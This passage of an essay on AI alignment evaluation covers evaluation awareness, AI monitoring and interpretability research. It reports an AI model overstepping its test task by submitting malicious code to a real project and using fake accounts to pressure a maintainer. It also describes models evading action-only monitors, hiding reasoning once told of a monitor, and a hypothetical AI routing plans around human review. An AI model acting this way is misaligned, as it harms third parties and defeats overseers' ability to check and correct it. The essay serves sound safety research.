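Developers now train their leading models on large amounts of human writing, much of it about AI and AI testing, so Cannell's approach of withholding knowledge does not apply to them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, discusses the consequences in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

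The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 concluded each time that it was in a test, or that it behaved better as a result. The figure also covers only tests, so it needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If the model wondered just as often there whether it was being evaluated, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from ordinary use, and its behavior in tests could still be a fair sample.

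Anthropic's audit tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that evidence from inside the model connects its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect on behavior. Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If developers could establish that it does, it would no longer matter whether Claude recognized a test.

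Without that estimate, it is hard to tell whether an improvement from one model to the next comes from better training or better recognition of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether training or awareness of evaluation explained why newer models behaved better, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

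Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an incident in AISI's tests of hacking ability. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The paper reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found no real-world harm.

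In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the evaluation. This is nearly the reverse of what Soares predicted, because the model could attempt a sophisticated attack but was poor at recognizing when its actions had real consequences, and believing that it was in a test did not make it behave well.

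The model may not have simply been mistaken, though. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, if they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. These results count against applying Soares's premises to the models of 2026, but they are weaker evidence about a later AGI that recognizes tests more reliably and has long-term plans to protect.

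A clean record can also mean that the monitors missed something. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of AISI's simulated tests, recent models were much more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out.

Developers can also test whether a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that AI agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once OpenAI told them about a monitor, though this doesn't show that their actions changed. Such comparisons are one of the better ways to test a model that may be hiding something, because they don't depend on catching it in an obviously bad act. They would fail against a model that guessed what the evaluators were comparing and kept its behavior the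 same.

### Finding misalignment and ruling it out

Mythos 5's behavior revealed a problem, but similar tests could not have shown that there was none. Suppose, in the invented example, that a safe AGI also misbehaves by accident in one test out of 10,000, while an unsafe one still misbehaves in one out of 100. A single clean test then raises the odds that the AGI is safe by about 1%. A single bad act divides those odds by 100, lowering a team's confidence that it is safe from 50% to about 1%.

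An AI's ability to recognize tests barely weakens the evidence from a bad act. If half of the possible unsafe AIs would never misbehave in a test, one bad act still lowers the team's confidence that its AI is safe from 50% to about 2%. Under the same assumption, no number of clean tests can raise that confidence above about 67%. Dismissing bad behavior because the AI thought it was in a simulation would therefore be a mistake, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment.

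Bad behavior is also persuasive evidence that an AI is misaligned. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (April 2025) that skeptics are unlikely to accept that an AI is seriously misaligned based only on measurements of its internals, and are more likely to act if somebody catches it doing something plainly bad. His argument is about convincing people to respond to a dangerous AI, so it doesn't support launching an AI just because nobody has caught it misbehaving.

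A bad act shows that something is wrong, but not always what. Mythos 5 may only have put too much weight on finishing its task, which is very different from planning a takeover. Developers will usually respond by retraining the model until the behavior stops. The model's record is then clean again, but it is ambiguous in the way Soares described, because the training may have changed the model's goals or only taught it which situations to be careful in. More tests of the same kind cannot settle which happened, so developers would need to look at how the model reaches its decisions.

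## Judging an AGI by understanding how it thinks

Soares set a high standard for cognitive interpretability, requiring developers to know which possible solutions the AGI searched through for each part of the problem, well enough to be sure that it never considered killing anyone.

Researchers can already identify some individual features of a network, such as a pattern of activity that appears whenever a text mentions dogs, but Soares asked for much more. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger called understanding some chosen piece of a model "best-case" transparency. "Worst-case" transparency means answering a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a plan to deceive people. Soares's standard is worst-case because the word "never" covers all of the AGI's thinking. Developers who understood 95% of a network and found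 nothing wrong could still miss deception in the other 5%. Hubinger pointed out that they could also miss it in the parts they understood, if it arose from how those parts interact.

### Why Soares was doubtful

Soares's main reason for doubt was that developers train AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a network's output improves, and nobody decides what any one number is for, so people understand very little about how the network thinks. He also expected things to go wrong by default, because almost any long-term goal gives an AGI a reason to gather resources and to keep people from shutting it down. He saw society doing far less to resist that default than he thought necessary.

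How well a team needs to understand its system depends on what training produces by default. Partial understanding might be enough to raise the team's confidence above 50% if training usually produced friendly systems, but if it usually produces hostile ones, the team needs strong evidence that its own system is an exception.

In a later essay, Soares suggested how researchers could show they understand a trained system. They could write programs by hand that do part of what the network has learned to do and that nobody knew how to write before, or predict its strange mistakes before anyone observes them. Someone who had discussed the essay with Soares reported that Soares saw real progress, and gave the example of Neel Nanda, who worked out how a small network does modular arithmetic (the kind people use to add hours on a clock). But nobody had predicted the specific abilities of large models.

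One commenter thought Soares's tests were too demanding. Rewriting a network as a clean program requires understanding its algorithms in detail, but developers may only need to know which kinds of training reliably produce good large-scale behavior. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. The objection is fair, although the commenter argued only that a comparable theory of training might exist.

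Soares also warned that people who understand a system better will see how to make it more capable, and he expected those gains to come first. Interpretability research could then speed up the arrival of the systems people need it to understand.

### Deception without a deceptive thought

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (March 2023), Soares explained why inspecting an AI's thoughts one at a time may not be enough. Researchers at large AI companies had suggested to him that they could just train AI not to deceive. He answered with a story he called fanciful, about an AI that designs biology experiments and sends the instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought that looks like the start of deception.

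The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI's training blocks it from thinking about avoiding review. It can still notice a pattern in the delays and treat them as an obstacle. When its thinking keeps stalling, it restates the problem in abstract terms and solves that version, a general technique that has worked on other problems. The solution is a way of sending the instructions that makes careful review less likely. The AI has got around its overseers without having any thought that its training would block as deceptive.

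Developers can't train away the separate steps, because noticing patterns, working around obstacles and restating problems are a large part of being intelligent. They also can't check every combination, since an AI with only 100 such techniques could arrange them in ten billion sequences of five steps. Soares's underlying point was that deceiving the operators would help this AI reach its goals. A system that is good at discovering useful facts is always at risk of discovering that deception would help.

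Soares saw two ways to prevent this deception. Developers could build an AI with goals that deception would not serve, or they could understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless patterns begin to combine into deceptive ones. The first seems more promising than the story suggests. An AI that wanted its overseers to be well informed could use the same flexible thinking to notice that a plan would mislead them, whereas the AI in the story has only learned to avoid certain thoughts. But a team would have to know which kind of AI it had trained, and the two might look alike to anyone checking for deceptive thoughts.

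Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) commented on a draft that most people who want honest AI would train it to report its internal workings faithfully, not just penalize deception. He also asked why the AI would take such an exotic route when more ordinary ones should be available. Soares thought this was a fair question. He expected training for honest reports to run into a similar problem, because an AI may understand its own thinking without caring about reporting it.

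### An AGI made of short human thoughts

Some researchers hoped to build systems whose thinking would be understandable from the start. Christiano's earlier plan, which Soares classed as a hybrid approach, had this aim. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed combining solutions to easier subproblems to train AI on problems too complicated for people to judge directly. They found that AI trained this way could learn complex behavior efficiently in algorithmic test environments.

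Ajeya Cotra's summary of the plan, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses the example of a personal assistant. A person trains an AI to do the job as they would, then delegates to many copies of it. One copy schedules meetings, another chooses lunch and a third balances the client's budget. Together, the person and the copies make better decisions than the person could alone. Developers then train a new, faster AI to reproduce the team's decisions, give the person copies of that one, and repeat. Both the delegation and the retraining have to preserve alignment every time.

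As Soares understood it, developers would trust the finished system because its thinking was made of human-like parts. They would trust the parts because they could compare them with real human thoughts and because experience had shown that the parts worked as intended. That experience is evidence about the parts, so developers would also need an argument about how the parts fit together to trust the whole system.

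Soares doubted that the first AGIs would have a design that fits this plan. He also asked how anyone could combine human-like pieces of reasoning into a design for nanotechnology, why a similar combination could not produce nanotechnology that kills everyone, and how developers would tell the two apart. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives a small example of the problem. One group of AI assistants decides that more views would increase YouTube's revenue. Another group, which does not know why anyone wants more views, raises the total by counting each view three times, even though every assistant is trying to help. The plan did not yet include a reliable way to prevent this.

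Repetition makes the requirement stricter. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 100 rounds would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the overall chance to stay above 50%, each round would need a chance of more than 99.3%. Christiano hoped that errors would shrink instead of accumulating, because an AI that worries about whether it is helping will want to get better at noticing when it isn't. According to the FAQ, he accepted that this might be wrong and said he would be far more pessimistic about the plan if it were.

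### Getting an AI to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for ARC, considers an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses the series whose predicted video people like best. Some actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The AI must in some sense know about the tampering, since it predicts the video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the AI to tell people what it knows.

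Developers could train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions, on cases simple enough for people to know the answers. But two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. One would translate what the AI knows into human terms, and the other would work out what a person watching the video would believe and say that. Their answers agree whenever people are right. Where people label a case wrongly, training favors the second reporter, because it copies the mistake. The two reporters start to disagree when the AI does something too complicated for people to follow, which is when people most need an honest answer.

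Soares thought ELK was another kind of hybrid. It would provide tools for understanding an AGI, but developers would trust those tools because they had seen them work. Developers could confirm the reporter's answers only where they had another way of knowing the truth, so the reporter's track record would have the same gap as the AGI's own. Still, Soares later wrote that a solution to ELK that worked in the worst case would teach people something about deep deceptiveness.

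ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed solutions. It evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000, but it published counterexamples that it thought would defeat several approaches. Christiano and colleagues had expected that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress or would clearly understand why the problem was hard.

### Hubinger's training stories

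Hubinger had proposed that anyone training an AI should be able to tell a "training story" about it. The story's goal describes the algorithm the developer wants the system to learn and why any system using that algorithm would be safe. Its rationale explains why training will produce that algorithm and not another that performs equally well. For example, a developer might expect an image classifier to recognize cats by the same cues people use. Researchers have since found that such classifiers often use different cues, so this story would be partly false even if the classifier worked.

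Soares thought Hubinger expected the justification to come mostly from systems with a long track record and unknown inner workings, but allowed that he might have misunderstood. Hubinger replied in the comments that Soares had misunderstood him. He considered cognitive interpretability "probably the only way we can plausibly get high levels of confidence" in a training process. If developers can see what a system is learning, they can correct problems as they arise, whereas a purely theoretical argument about what training tends to produce must be right before training starts.

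Soares and Hubinger agreed that confidence has to come from understanding, but disagreed about how likely people are to achieve it. In his tech tree, Hubinger saw scale as the only obstacle to understanding most of the individual pieces of a model, but he was much less optimistic about the next steps. If a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool stops showing this, the model may have stopped caring about gold coins, or it may still care without the tool detecting it. Hubinger wanted tools that would stay accurate under such training, and described progress toward them as "essentially nonexistent".

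A more recent paper, *You Are What You Eat* (2025), addresses the rationale half of a training story. It argues that developers who want to align a model through its training data need to understand how data shapes the model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behavior in new situations. It draws on a theory of Bayesian learning in which a learner can prefer a simple solution to a more accurate but more complex one. In the theory's standard form, the learner prefers the solution with the lowest score, which is roughly nL + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, L is the average error and λ measures complexity.

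Suppose a faithful version of human values has a λ that is 100 higher than that of a crude substitute. With 10,000 examples, the learner will select the substitute unless the substitute's average error is at least 0.09 higher. With a million examples, a difference of about 0.0014 is enough for the learner to select the faithful version. More data helps only if it includes cases where the substitute does worse. Otherwise, the learner will select the simpler substitute no matter how many examples there are. Real training at best approximates this theory, but the calculation shows how a model could learn the wrong values even from data with no mistakes.

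### Would an AGI think in words?

One of Soares's readers thought much of this difficulty might not arise. He argued that an AGI modeled on the brain would naturally have an inner monologue that people could read, and that deep learning would probably lead to something similar, since AI systems have to compress complex thoughts into language to communicate with people.

Another reader objected that most of their thinking is nonverbal. The first reader answered that a few brilliant people who think in words are enough to show that an inner monologue doesn't make a mind less efficient. He also believed that someone who lost the parts of the brain that produce the monologue could no longer carry out complex long-term plans. The monologue is at the top of a hierarchy in which lower levels handle more detail and mean less to an observer, and developers could monitor several of these levels at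 once.

A third participant supported trying to make AGI think as verbally as possible, but noted that this is a much weaker claim than saying it would do so naturally. To this participant, the hard parts of thinking seemed to happen without words even in very verbal people. Someone else reported being able to keep some thoughts out of their inner speech, though imperfectly. They had never had much reason to practice, but an AI under observation might have a strong one.

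The examples of verbal thinkers show that a mind can be intelligent and talkative, but they don't show that its speech contains the thoughts that matter. The claim about long-term plans is more useful. If an AI could not make such plans without putting them into words, people could look for dangerous plans in its words even if most of its other thinking stayed hidden.

### Reading what current models write

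Leading AI models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act, much as the first reader expected. One reason to think this text is informative is that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word, so it has to carry the results of a long calculation forward in the text. A plan that needs pages of working will probably leave traces there, but a quick decision, such as leaving a known fault out of a summary, may not. This fits AISI's view that monitoring is especially useful where bad behavior takes a lot of reasoning.

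The text has already revealed Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning about its victims, which would have been hard to infer from the attacks alone. That reasoning may not have caused the attacks, though, since the model often attacked even when it could say that real people would be harmed. How much evidence the text provides can also depend on whether a model knows that someone is reading it, as it did for OpenAI's agents.

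Developers can also spoil this evidence. If they penalize a model whenever its text reveals a bad intention, the model may lose the intention or only stop mentioning it. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares noted the same risk for interpretability tools.

Researchers can partly check the text by looking inside the network. They can alter an internal signal and see whether the model's behavior changes, which tests whether the signal affects its decisions. Such work can show that a mechanism exists and what it does in the cases studied, but it can't yet rule out another mechanism that would lead to a catastrophe, which is the worst-case question Hubinger described.

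### Estimating the risk from the mechanism

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's 2026 personal account of its current program, addresses this worst-case question directly. ARC hopes to watch a network during training, record each new structure as it forms, and use these records to estimate how likely the finished model is to cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate, without first needing to see an example of catastrophic behavior.

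ARC calls such a calculation "mechanistic". It must not rely on the assumption that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. The researcher illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scoring each one +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 score +1. Ordinary sampling would put the average score for all the numbers at 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and treats the unchecked numbers as unrelated to the checked ones, so its estimate rises only to about 0.00000004. The starting assumptions may be wrong, but ARC is betting that any such error will have an explanation that people can add to the estimator.

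The researcher dismisses proving a network safe one neuron at a time. No single neuron can be deceptive, because deception "lives in how the components interact". ARC therefore wants to divide a network's behavior into simple pieces that cannot work together toward a bad outcome. This is close to Soares's concern in *Deep Deceptiveness*, restated as a mathematical problem.

ARC can now estimate the average output of one basic type of network more efficiently than sampling can. That result holds on average for networks with randomly chosen weights, given random inputs, whereas trained networks are far from random. The researcher says ARC does not fully understand even one nontrivial case of identifying a network's structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on real-world inputs, and the program still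 needs a mathematical definition of good behavior. A more ambitious aim is to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as hacked cameras, but the researcher could not begin to explain how that would work.

An estimate of this kind would answer Soares's question differently from how he described. Developers might never understand how the AGI found its plan, but they would have an estimate of the chance of disaster. They would still need a reason to trust it. If that reason were a proof, it would have to cover trained networks facing real situations. If it were the estimator's past success, the method would be another hybrid, and the estimator would have to remain accurate for a system more capable than any researchers had tested it on.
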